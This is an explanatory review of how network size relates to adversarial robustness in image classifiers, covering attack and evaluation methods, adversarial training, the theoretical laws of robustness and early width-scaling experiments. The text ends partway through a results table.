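# Network size and robustness: are smaller neural networks less robust, and when does parameter count matter?

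## What "smaller" and "less robust" mean

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts. Image classifiers in current research have from under a million to several hundred million parameters, and language models can have many more. A network is robust if it keeps giving the right answer when something disturbs its input. Most research on robustness concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets them wrong.

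Researchers have long held that small networks are easier to fool in this way than large ones. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that networks with more parameters "tend to be more robust" than smaller ones of the same architecture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) called capacity, roughly the range of functions a network can represent, "crucial for robustness" in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) still starts from the premise that the standard defence typically needs large models and works much less well on lightweight ones.

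If that is right, it is a problem for phones, cars and other devices with room only for a small network. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) raised this worry about embedded hardware and then reported a counterexample. Attacks did about as much damage to a 512.6-megabyte network that labels every pixel of an image as to a 1.5-megabyte network that does the same task (roughly 128 million parameters against 0.4 million, at four bytes each). The larger network did better only against simple one-step attacks with perturbations large enough to see.

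The claim that smaller networks are less robust covers three questions. The practical question is whether the small networks that people build and publish are less robust than the large ones. Tests of published networks can answer it, but those networks differ in much besides size. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, a 2023 network with about 37 million parameters correctly classifies 67.31% of attacked images, while a 2020 network about seven times as large correctly classifies 57.14%, but the smaller network trained with 20 million extra synthetic images and the larger one with none. The causal question is whether adding parameters to a network makes it more robust when the data, the training method and everything else stay fixed. The question of necessity is whether there is a size below which no network can be robust, however it is trained.

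Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Small networks might do worse in practice only because their developers spend less on training them. Extra parameters might help on average even if some well-designed small network would do just as well. And a minimum size might exist but be far smaller than any network in use, so it wouldn't explain differences between the networks people compare.

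### Adversarial examples and attacks

Let $g$ be a classifier that gives each class $k$ a score $g_k(x)$ and picks the class with the highest score, and let $x$ be an image that it correctly assigns to class $c$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example as any valid image $z$ for which

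$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,z) \leq \epsilon,$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit. Without the limit the definition would be empty, since an attacker could simply replace a horse with a ship.

Robustness is usually tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 pixels by 32. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, and the attacker may usually change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8, about 3% of the scale. This limit is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \leq 8/255$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation and the subscript means that only the largest single change counts. The limit is meant to be too small to change an image's true label, and it usually is. But Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment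 Studies*, showed people the attacked images that fooled their best network and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, so a score near 90% is about as good as a person's.

Researchers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD) to find adversarial examples. The attack starts from a random perturbation within the limit. It computes the gradient of the network's loss (a number that grows as the answer gets worse) with respect to the pixels, then moves each pixel value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. It returns any value that exceeds the limit to the edge, then repeats the process from the gradient calculation. More repetitions can lower the network's accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks got 56.1% of images right against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD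 and 45.8% against twenty.

Those three figures describe the same unchanged network, which illustrates a general problem with measuring robustness through attacks. An attack can prove that an image is vulnerable but not that it is safe, because a better attack might succeed where the first one failed. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that computing a network's true accuracy under attack is intractable in general, so every attack gives only an upper bound. The bound from PGD can be far too high. Croce and Hein trace this to PGD's fixed step size and to the standard loss function, whose gradient vanishes when the network is very confident, leaving the attack no direction to follow.

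Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, and one that queries the network without using gradients. Each attack is tried only on the images where the earlier ones failed, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. When Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published models, accuracy under attack was more than 10% lower than reported for 13 of them. Weak attacks can therefore distort comparisons of size, because if the larger of two networks happens to have uninformative gradients, a weak attack will make it look robust.

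### Adversarial training

Ordinary training gives next to no protection at these limits, whatever the size of the network. The ordinarily trained reference model on RobustBench, again with about 37 million parameters, gets 94.78% of clean test images right and 0.0% of attacked ones. The top entry manages 93.68% and 73.71%. It owes the difference to adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs that an attack has already altered. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard form:

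$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

$L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ is the loss of a network with parameters $\theta$ on the image $x$ plus a perturbation $\delta$, when the correct label is $y$. The set $S$ contains every perturbation within the limit, and the inner maximum finds the one that gives the highest loss. PGD approximates this maximum in practice. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and labels from the data distribution $D$. The outer minimum represents training, which looks for the parameters that make this average worst-case loss as low as possible.

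The formula also shows why size might matter. If the training images were points on a page, a straight line might be enough to separate two classes. But when each point grows into a small square, representing the set of its allowed perturbations, that line may cut through some of the squares. Separating the classes then takes a more crooked boundary, which the network must be able to represent. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks could produce an accurate classifier. This suggests that robustness may require a larger network, but the failure of one training method doesn't prove that the small networks have no robust setting of their weights.

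### How to count size

Most of the parameters in an image classifier sit in its convolutions, layers that slide small filters across an image or across the output of the previous layer. A convolution with filters $k$ pixels wide and high, $c_{in}$ input channels and $c_{out}$ output channels has

$$k \cdot k \cdot c_{in} \cdot c_{out}$$

weights. A 3×3 convolution from 512 channels to 512 has 3 × 3 × 512 × 512, or about 2.36 million. Doubling the width of a network doubles both $c_{in}$ and $c_{out}$ and so roughly quadruples the count, while doubling the depth adds as many layers again and roughly doubles it.

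In wide residual networks, the most common architecture in this field, the parameter count grows roughly in proportion to depth and to the square of width. The name of each network gives its depth and width, so WRN-40-4 has 40 convolutional layers and four times the channels of the original thin design. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) lists 0.6, 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million parameters for 40-layer networks of width 1, 2, 4 and 8. In the networks of Bartoldson and colleagues, going from 40 to 82 layers at width 4 raises the count from 9 to 20 million.

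Two networks of equal size can therefore have very different shapes. WRN-40-4 has 8.9 million parameters in 40 layers, close in size to a thin residual network with 10.2 million parameters in 1,001 layers. The location of the parameters also matters. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that removing channels from the last stage of a network can raise its robustness. *GRAPE* (2026) concludes that capacity "is not a one-dimensional concept", and parameter count is at best a rough measure of it.

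Parameter count also doesn't measure computation, which researchers express in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A convolution applies the same weights at every position, so the number of multiply-adds it needs is its weight count times the number of positions. On a 14×14 grid, the layer with 2.36 million weights needs about 462 million. In *MobileNets*, Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017) ran the same compact network design for phones on smaller and smaller images. Shrinking the images from 224 pixels a side to 128 reduced the computation from 569 million multiply-adds to 186 million, while the parameter count stayed at 4.2 million. The computation needed for training also depends on how many examples are used and how they are treated. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the ten-step attack customary in adversarial training makes each training step take nine times as much computation.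 Comparing networks at equal size is therefore a different experiment from comparing them at equal compute, and the two may well have different winners.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of size and design. For each of four architectures, Lee and Chung trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10 with several forms of robust training, then counted the training images that none of the 60 learned to classify robustly. Out of 50,000 images, there were 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for the mid-sized ResNet-18, 1,697 for WRN-28-10 and 1,559 for WRN-34-10. They attribute the decline to capacity, which is a natural reading, but MobileNet-V2 also builds its layers differently from a wide residual network. Between the two wide networks, which differ only in depth, the count drops by just 138.

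### How to measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Robust accuracy is usually the main figure reported, but it can make larger networks look more robust simply because they tend to have higher clean accuracy. For this reason, Kurakin and colleagues used the ratio of attacked to clean accuracy when they varied the size of a network. Work on language models more often reports attack success rate. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues compute this rate only on inputs that the model got right before the attack, since otherwise a mistake might reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness.

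Attack success rate equals one minus the ratio of robust to clean accuracy, provided both refer to the same attack and test set, because an input that the network already gets wrong cannot count as robust. Robust accuracy can rank networks differently from these two measures. Suppose a small model has 80% clean accuracy and 48% under attack, and a large one has 88% and 51%. The large model has higher robust accuracy but a lower ratio, about 58% compared with 60%.

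| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ratio | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (hypothetical) | 80% | 48% | 0.60 | 40% |
| Large (hypothetical) | 88% | 51% | 0.58 | 42% |
| Narrow ResNet, Mądry and colleagues | 79.4% | 43.7% | 0.55 | 45% |
| Same network, ten times wider, Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 45.8% | 0.52 | 48% |

The large model has higher robust accuracy, but the small one has a better ratio. The lower half of the table shows the same reversal in a real experiment on CIFAR-10 with adversarially trained networks.

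The right measure depends on the purpose. Someone who has to deploy one of the two models under attack wants the most correct answers and should take the large one. Someone who asks whether size makes a network harder to fool might prefer the ratio, but the ratio can fall when a model classifies more images correctly. Out of 1,000 images, the small model gets 800 right and keeps 480 of them under attack. Suppose the large model gets the same 800 right, keeps the same 480, and classifies 80 more images correctly, of which 30 survive the attack. The large model is at least as good on every image, but its ratio is lower (510 out of 880, or 58%, compared with 60%) because the additional images are hard ones that an attack flips easily.

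A useless network can have a perfect ratio of attacked to clean accuracy. A network that predicts the same class for every image gets 10% of CIFAR-10 right with or without an attack, so its ratio is 1 and the attack success rate is zero. It also scores perfectly on perturbation stability, the share of predictions, right or wrong, that no allowed perturbation changes. A ratio above 1 indicates a defective test. For example, one network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on single-step attacks scored 76.6% on clean images and 87.6% on attacked ones, because it had learned to recognise traces of the correct label that the attack left in the image.

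Larger networks sometimes score higher under more than one measure of robustness. In *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, Borji (2022) trained 26 small image classifiers of roughly ten thousand to a million parameters and plotted the average of their clean and robust accuracy against size. The scores rose with size, and the trend was weaker but still present after he divided each score by the network's clean accuracy. The choice of attack can also affect which networks score higher. In *MultiRobustBench* (2023), which scores networks against many types of attack at once, ResNet-101 had much higher clean accuracy than ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, but the two smaller networks had better robustness scores.

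### Other things called robustness

"Robustness" also covers accuracy under natural changes to images, such as blur or snow, where no attacker picks the worst case; language models' resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass safety training; and resistance to data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Size may affect each of these differently. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), as an image classifier's internal bottleneck narrowed to a fifth of its full width, accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%. Accuracy on clean images fell along with it, but adversarial robustness was low at every width.

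## Theoretical limits on how robust a small network can be

A proof could show that a network is too small to be robust because it covers every possible setting of the weights, which failed training runs do not. The best-known such results are the laws of robustness, under which a network with too few parameters can fit noisy training data only with a function that is steep somewhere. Other theorems set an upper bound on steepness that rises as a network gets wider or deeper, and some researchers interpret them as evidence that size harms robustness.

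### The Lipschitz constant

Suppose a network $f$ gives each image a single number whose sign decides between two classes, and training pushes that number towards +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

Here $\|x-x'\|$ is the straight-line distance between two inputs. If $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is 5, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.5. An image with output +1 therefore keeps its class under every perturbation shorter than 1/5, or $1/\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ in general. Wu, Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the loss in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*. An attack with perturbation limit $\epsilon$ can raise the loss by at most $\epsilon$ times the loss's Lipschitz constant near the image.

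A network with a high constant may still be hard to fool, because the constant describes only the steepest spot anywhere, which may lie far from any real image. The constant also depends on the scale of the outputs. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) points out that rescaling a classifier's scores changes the constant but not the predictions. Most of the theorems below avoid this scaling problem because their labels lie between −1 and +1, which fixes the scale.

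### A conjecture for two-layer networks

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, asked how smooth a small network can be if it has to fit its data. They considered networks with one hidden layer of $k$ neurons,

$$f(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} a_\ell\,\psi(w_\ell\cdot x+b_\ell),$$

where $\psi$ is a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their data are $n$ random points on a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, each with a random label of +1 or −1. These labels have no pattern, so the network has to memorise them. The conjecture is that, with high probability, every such network that fits the data has

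$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\geq c\,\sqrt{n/k}$$

for some fixed constant $c$.

About $n/d$ neurons are enough to memorise the labels of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training points in 3,072 dimensions, that is roughly 16 neurons, and the conjectured bound on the Lipschitz constant is then $c\sqrt{d}$, or about $55c$. To keep the Lipschitz constant from growing with the data, a network would need about one neuron per point, or 50,000, which is $d$ times as many as it needs for memorisation alone.

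One neuron per point is also enough. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere lie far apart, so Bubeck and colleagues could give each training point $x_i$ with label $y_i$ a ReLU neuron of its own:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}10\,y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i\cdot x-0.9)$$

Each neuron is active only near its own point, where it contributes exactly that point's label. The Lipschitz constant on the sphere is 10 for any number of points, as long as the dimension is high enough to keep them apart.

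The lower bound was harder to prove. Bubeck and colleagues proved it when $n$ is about as large as $d$, and for polynomial activation functions of degree $q$ when $n$ is about $d^q$. They also proved a weaker version for all sizes, which replaces the Lipschitz constant with an upper estimate of it based on the weight matrix. In their experiments, the maximum gradient stayed roughly constant as $d$ grew in networks with $k=n$, but rose roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ in networks with $k=10n/d$.

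*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture, up to one logarithmic factor, for ReLU and every other continuous activation made of straight pieces. Because the weights may be arbitrarily large, there is no finite list of networks to check. The proof instead relies on the fact that each ReLU neuron puts a kink in the function along a flat surface, and kinks on different surfaces can't cancel. If the whole function is smooth, every kink must therefore be mild, which limits the possible functions even when the weights are huge. The proof counts distinct kinks, so redundant neurons don't help. The conjecture is still open without the logarithmic factor and for general smooth activation functions.

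### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, extended the idea from two-layer networks to almost any model with $p$ adjustable parameters. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the input is known. No predictor can have a lower expected squared error than this on new data. A model whose training error is lower by some margin $\tau$ has therefore memorised part of the noise. With high probability, every such model satisfies

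$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f(x_i)-y_i)^2\leq\sigma^2-\tau\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;\mathrm{Lip}(f)\geq\tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Omega$ means "at least this order, apart from constants and logarithms". Fitting $n$ points takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays fixed takes about $nd$. For two-layer networks, $p$ is about $kd$, so the bound becomes the conjectured $\sqrt{n/k}$.

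The theorem requires label noise because without it a small, smooth function might be correct everywhere, and then no lower bound could hold. Bubeck and Sellke note that a developer could avoid the bound in practice by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level.

The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry. This is a property of many high-dimensional distributions, under which every smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data. Formally, for some constant $c$, every bounded function with Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$, and every $t\geq 0$,

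$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\geq t\big)\leq 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2c\Lambda^2}\right).$$

With $d=3{,}072$, $c=1$ and $\Lambda=10$, the function differs from its average by 1 or more at fewer than one point in two million. Gaussian data and uniform data on a sphere or cube have this property. So does data on some curved surfaces of lower dimension, which matters because real images probably occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. The theorem also applies to mixtures of such distributions.

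Finally, the law requires that a small change in the parameters cause only a limited change in the function, and that no parameter be extremely large. Otherwise a single parameter could encode a huge number of functions. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that, with high probability, can match at least three quarters of a set of random labels, even when the number of labels grows exponentially with $d$. Its Lipschitz constant is at most of order $d^{3/2}$. The network violates the law, but its activation function is so contrived that they can't describe it explicitly.

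The proof starts with one fixed function. To fit random labels of +1 and −1, it must be near +1 on about half of the points and near −1 on the rest. By isoperimetry, at least one of those two values is very rare if the function is smooth, with a probability of at most about $\exp(-d/\Lambda^2)$. The chance that the function fits all $n$ independent points is then at most about $\exp(-nd/\Lambda^2)$. Among $N$ candidate functions, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most

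$$N\exp\!\left(-\frac{nd}{\Lambda^2}\right)=\exp\!\left(\log N-\frac{nd}{\Lambda^2}\right).$$

A model with $p$ real parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but rounding its parameters to a fine grid leaves a finite number $N$ of functions, where $\log N$ is roughly proportional to $p$. A fit is therefore likely only if $p$ is at least about $nd/\Lambda^2$, or equivalently, only if $\Lambda$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

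Bubeck and Sellke also showed that the bound can hardly be improved. Their construction places a smooth bump at each training point, with a height equal to the point's label. Storing the points and labels takes $n(d+1)$ numbers, and the Lipschitz constant doesn't grow with $n$ or $d$. If only $p$ parameters are available, fewer than this, the construction projects the data onto $p/n$ dimensions. This moves the points closer together, so the bumps must be about $\sqrt{nd/p}$ times steeper. With 50,000 points and one million parameters, the projection keeps 20 of the 3,072 dimensions and the bumps become about 12 times steeper. The construction shows how many parameters smooth memorisation of the training set needs. But because it outputs zero away from the bumps, it doesn't show how many a network needs to classify new images robustly.

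In deep networks a shared weight counts once, so the usual parameter count of a convolutional network applies. The general bound for $H$ layers is of order $\sqrt{nd/(Hp)}$, so depth might allow more smoothness for the same number of parameters, but the factor $H$ mostly disappears if the product of the layers' maximum amplifications stays moderate. For a network with at most $s$ nonzero weights, $s$ replaces $p$, apart from a logarithm of the full size. Bubeck and Sellke conclude that the law still applies to a small network distilled from a large one.

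### What the law predicts for image data

For CIFAR-10, with $n=50{,}000$ and $d=3{,}072$, the product $nd$ is 153.6 million. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is $\sqrt{153.6}$, or about 12.4, for a network with one million parameters and about 1.75 for one with fifty million.

Scaling the pixel values so that the two most distant possible images are 1 apart makes these numbers comparable with an attack. The usual perturbation of 8/255 per value has a length of at most 8/255, or 0.031. Over that distance, a function with a constant of 12.4 changes by at most 0.39, which is too little to turn an output of +1 negative. A change of sign would require a constant of about 32, and the bound is that high only for networks with fewer than about 150,000 parameters. Any function that outputs +1 for one image and −1 for another already has a constant of at least 2, so the bound of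 1.75 for fifty million parameters adds no further restriction.

The bound becomes far weaker with explicit constants. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves a version with a factor of $\tau/512$ in front and a logarithm under the square root. Even with the largest possible $\tau$ and an isoperimetry constant of 1, the bound for one million parameters falls from 12.4 to about 0.012. At 95% confidence, a separate condition on sample size holds for 50,000 images only if $\tau$ is at least 0.69. For labels of +1 and −1, that means more than a fifth of them are wrong. Peter did not try to optimise these constants, and better ones may be possible. For now the law describes how smoothness scales with size but doesn't give a minimum size for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

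The choice of $d$ matters too. Neighbouring pixels are strongly related, so images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values. The number of independent directions is the data's effective dimension, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with this number in place of $d$. They cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and about 40 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. If CIFAR-10 also had an effective dimension of 40, the bound would shrink by a factor of almost nine:

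| Parameters | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ with $d=3{,}072$ | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ with $d=40$ (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12.4 | 1.41 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.45 |
| 50 million | 1.75 | 0.20 |
| 154 million | 1.0 | 0.11 |

The estimates may not carry over directly, because isoperimetry depends on the scale of the data as well as their number of dimensions. Data confined to a smaller region behave as if they had more dimensions.

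Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at roughly three million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts a requirement of one to ten million parameters, which is closer to these results than the tens of thousands predicted by the classical rule of one parameter per data point. For ImageNet, they assumed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values and estimated that 10 to 100 billion parameters were needed. The robust networks of the time had 100 million to a billion, and they raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models don't exist yet simply because networks are too small. But they also cite an estimate of 40 for the effective dimension, which would give only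 about 560 million parameters, a size that networks had already reached.

They call this discussion "highly speculative". The comparison is also inexact because the law concerns training error and the network's steepest slope, measured using straight-line distance, whereas Mądry and colleagues measured accuracy on new images with a limit on how much each pixel could change.

### Extensions of the law

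Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, removed the assumption about the shape of the data. They proved a lower bound of order $\tau\sqrt{n/p}$ for any distribution inside a ball of radius 1. This bound doesn't depend on the dimension $d$, and for CIFAR-10 with one million parameters $\sqrt{n/p}$ is only 0.22. They describe the result as confirming the 2020 conjecture for networks with moderate weights. However, that conjecture counts neurons, and each neuron has about $d$ weights, so in terms of parameters it is stronger than their bound by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. The weaker bound also doesn't show that $n$ parameters are enough, and data with isoperimetry still requires about $nd$.

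Wu, Huang and Zhang proved a second bound, of order $\tau n^{1/d}$, that applies however many parameters a model has. If a ball contains enough points, some points with different labels will be close together, and any function that fits them must be steep. For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.004, so the bound has no practical effect. It matters only when the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension.

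Other work replaces the squared error, which is an odd choice for a classifier. Bubeck and Sellke already covered any bounded loss that changes smoothly with the model's output. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, cite a later extension by Das, Batra and Srivastava to a family that includes common classification losses. Von Berg and colleagues went further and used the plain error rate. Instead of the Lipschitz constant they considered the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier puts in another class. Under isoperimetry and some regularity conditions, a classifier that fits noisy labels has an average distance of at most order

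$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}.$$

This is the reciprocal of Bubeck and Sellke's rate, and about $nd$ parameters are again needed to keep the distance from shrinking as the dataset grows. The proof covers finite families of classifiers, where $p$ is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the family and is at least $n$. It also covers networks with discontinuous outputs, such as those with quantized weights.

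Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit all the training data while its average squared slope is exponentially small, even though it must be steep somewhere. Their original law alone therefore doesn't show that typical images are easy to attack. Using an average distance closes this gap. They also mention the Barron norm, a different measure of smoothness for two-layer networks, under which size and smoothness don't conflict.

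Peter relaxed several assumptions about the data and outputs. The same rate holds for some distributions with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows, provided the model isn't too large for the number of examples. It also holds for sequences in which each input depends on the one before. For models with several outputs, such as one score per class, the bound is just as strong if it applies to the outputs' combined Lipschitz constants.

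Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robustness on new data. More and colleagues made part of the connection. If a model has a training error of $\hat R$ and a Lipschitz constant of $\Lambda$, an attack with limit $\epsilon$ raises its training error to at most

$$\left(\sqrt{\hat R}+\Lambda\epsilon\right)^2.$$

On new data, the error under attack can't be below the noise level $\sigma^2$. Suppose the noise level is 0.1, the model fits its training data perfectly and $\Lambda\epsilon$ is 0.2. Its training error under attack is then at most 0.04, but its test error under attack is at least 0.1. A smooth model that has memorised noise will therefore look more robust on its training data than it is on new data. More and colleagues then derived lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant from this gap. Across all smooth functions, the bound is still of order $n^{1/d}$, but among functions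 with low error under attack it also depends on the size of the perturbation. None of these bounds involves the number of parameters, so we can't use them to determine whether a larger network would be more robust on new images.

### Upper bounds that grow with width and depth

*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* contains a theorem that seems to favour small networks. It concerns fully connected networks whose weights are independent Gaussian random numbers, as they typically are at the start of training. If layer $j$ has $m_j$ neurons and its weights have standard deviation $s_j$, the expected Lipschitz constant of a network with $H$ layers is at most

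$$\prod_{j=1}^{H}\left(\sqrt{m_{j-1}}+\sqrt{m_j}\right)s_j.$$

If all layers have the same width $m$ and standard deviation $s$, every factor equals $2\sqrt{m}\,s$. Quadrupling the width at fixed $s$ doubles every factor, and the bound grows exponentially with depth if the factor exceeds 1. The paper concludes from this that wider and deeper models tend to be less robust.

This growth with width depends on keeping $s$ fixed, which standard initialization schemes don't do. He initialization, a common choice for ReLU networks, gives the hidden weights a variance of $2/m$. Each factor then becomes

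$$2\sqrt{m}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}=2\sqrt{2}\approx 2.83,$$

and the width cancels. A ten-layer network has the same bound, about 33,000, at width 100 and at width 10,000. (The first layer can be an exception. If its weights have a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs, its factor still rises with width.) Depth continues to raise the bound exponentially, but the bound multiplies the worst case of every layer, as if the direction that one layer amplifies most were always the direction that the next one amplifies most. The true constant may be far lower.

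Wu, Chen and colleagues analysed networks during training, but only while the weights stay close to their random start. Very wide networks can fit their data in this way, a regime that theorists call lazy training. For a fully connected ReLU network of width $m$ and depth $H$, they showed that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most of order

$$\sqrt{mH}$$

everywhere within the perturbation limit. Four times the width doubles this ceiling. They take it as an explanation for why wider networks are more vulnerable, and they also measured larger local Lipschitz constants in wider networks after adversarial training. But a higher ceiling only permits steeper gradients, and the proof contains no matching lower bound to show that they occur.

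Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, studied width, depth and initialization together in order to reconcile these results with the laws of robustness. They measured how much a small random perturbation changes the output on average, estimated from the gradient. For lazy training with He initialization, $d$ inputs and $o$ outputs, this sensitivity per unit of perturbation is at most of order

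$$\sqrt{\frac{H^3m}{d}}\;e^{-m/H^3}+\sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}.$$

As the width grows, the first term rises to a peak at $m=H^3/2$ and then falls toward zero. The peak is at 32 neurons per layer for a four-layer network and at 500 for a ten-layer one. So in this analysis, extra width raises the bound in narrow networks and lowers it in wider ones, until only $\sqrt{o/d}$ remains, which depends on neither width nor depth. For two-layer networks whose weights move far from their initial values, Zhu and colleagues found that width helps under every initialization they considered, though their proof covers only the early part of training.

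The effect of depth depends on the initialization. With He initialization, the bound increases with depth at a fixed width, but only polynomially. LeCun initialization, an older scheme, gives the hidden weights a variance of $1/m$ instead of $2/m$, which multiplies the bound by $(1/\sqrt{2})^{H-2}$, or 1/16 for ten layers. Depth then appears to help a great deal, but much of this may be an effect of scale. ReLU sets about half of the neurons to zero, so with a variance of $1/m$ the signal shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ at every layer. At the start of training, the outputs therefore shrink along with their sensitivity, and smaller scores alone don't make a classifier harder to fool.

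Zhu and colleagues also consider random perturbations, while an attacker looks for the worst one. Even if random noise barely affects a network, a small perturbation in a particular direction can still change its answer.

### Why the two sets of results are compatible

The laws of robustness are lower bounds for every network that fits noisy data, including the smoothest one its size allows. The theorems about random weights and lazy training are upper bounds for networks at or near a random start. Quadrupling the width of a fully connected network of fixed depth multiplies its parameters by roughly sixteen, which reduces Bubeck and Sellke's lower bound to a quarter and doubles the $\sqrt{mH}$ upper bound. The two bounds apply to different functions, and these changes are compatible because a larger network can represent both smoother and steeper fits to the data.

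A wide network can reproduce any narrower network of the same design if its extra weights are zero, so the best achievable robustness can't decline as width increases. Training a wider network can still produce a less robust function, and the result depends on the initialization, the training method and the data as well as on size.

None of these theorems shows that a large trained network is robust. Wu, Huang and Zhang state that having enough parameters is necessary but not sufficient. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues, who found that random-feature models remain non-robust by their measure however many parameters they have. In these models, training adjusts only the last layer, and the layers below it are random and fixed. But for some models that approximate lazily trained networks, about $nd$ parameters were enough to reach the smoothness that the law permits.

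## Experiments that change only the size of an image classifier

The theorems leave open whether training makes a larger network smoother or steeper. Since 2016, researchers have tested this by training one design at several sizes on the same data and attacking the trained networks. With adversarial training, the larger networks nearly always had higher robust accuracy, though often by only a few percentage points. With standard training, the early studies disagreed on whether larger networks were more or less robust.

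### Inception v3 at half to twice its width

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues varied the size of Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, by multiplying the number of filters in every convolution by factors from 0.5 to 2. The largest network had about sixteen times as many parameters as the smallest. They trained two networks of each size on ImageNet, one with standard training and one with adversarial training.

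Adversarial training replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with attacked versions. The attack took a single step towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. Its perturbation limit varied randomly between images, up to 16 on the 255-point pixel scale, because networks trained at one fixed limit became robust only at that limit. The tests applied the same one-step attack and two iterative ones to every network. The first iterative attack repeats the step towards the least likely class, and the second, the basic iterative method, repeatedly raises the loss on the correct class.

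With standard training, a middle-sized network had the highest ratio of accuracy under attack to accuracy on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that networks gain robustness with size until they are large enough "to overfit in some respect". With adversarial training, the ratio for one-step attacks rose with size and approached 1 at twice the normal width. For iterative attacks it also tended to rise, with some exceptions, but no network came close to 1.

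The iterative results need caution because one-step training gave so little protection against iterative attacks. These are the accuracies of the network at its normal width, which classified about 78% of clean images correctly under either kind of training:

| Attack, with a limit of 16/255 | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
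| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 25.9% | 23.2% |

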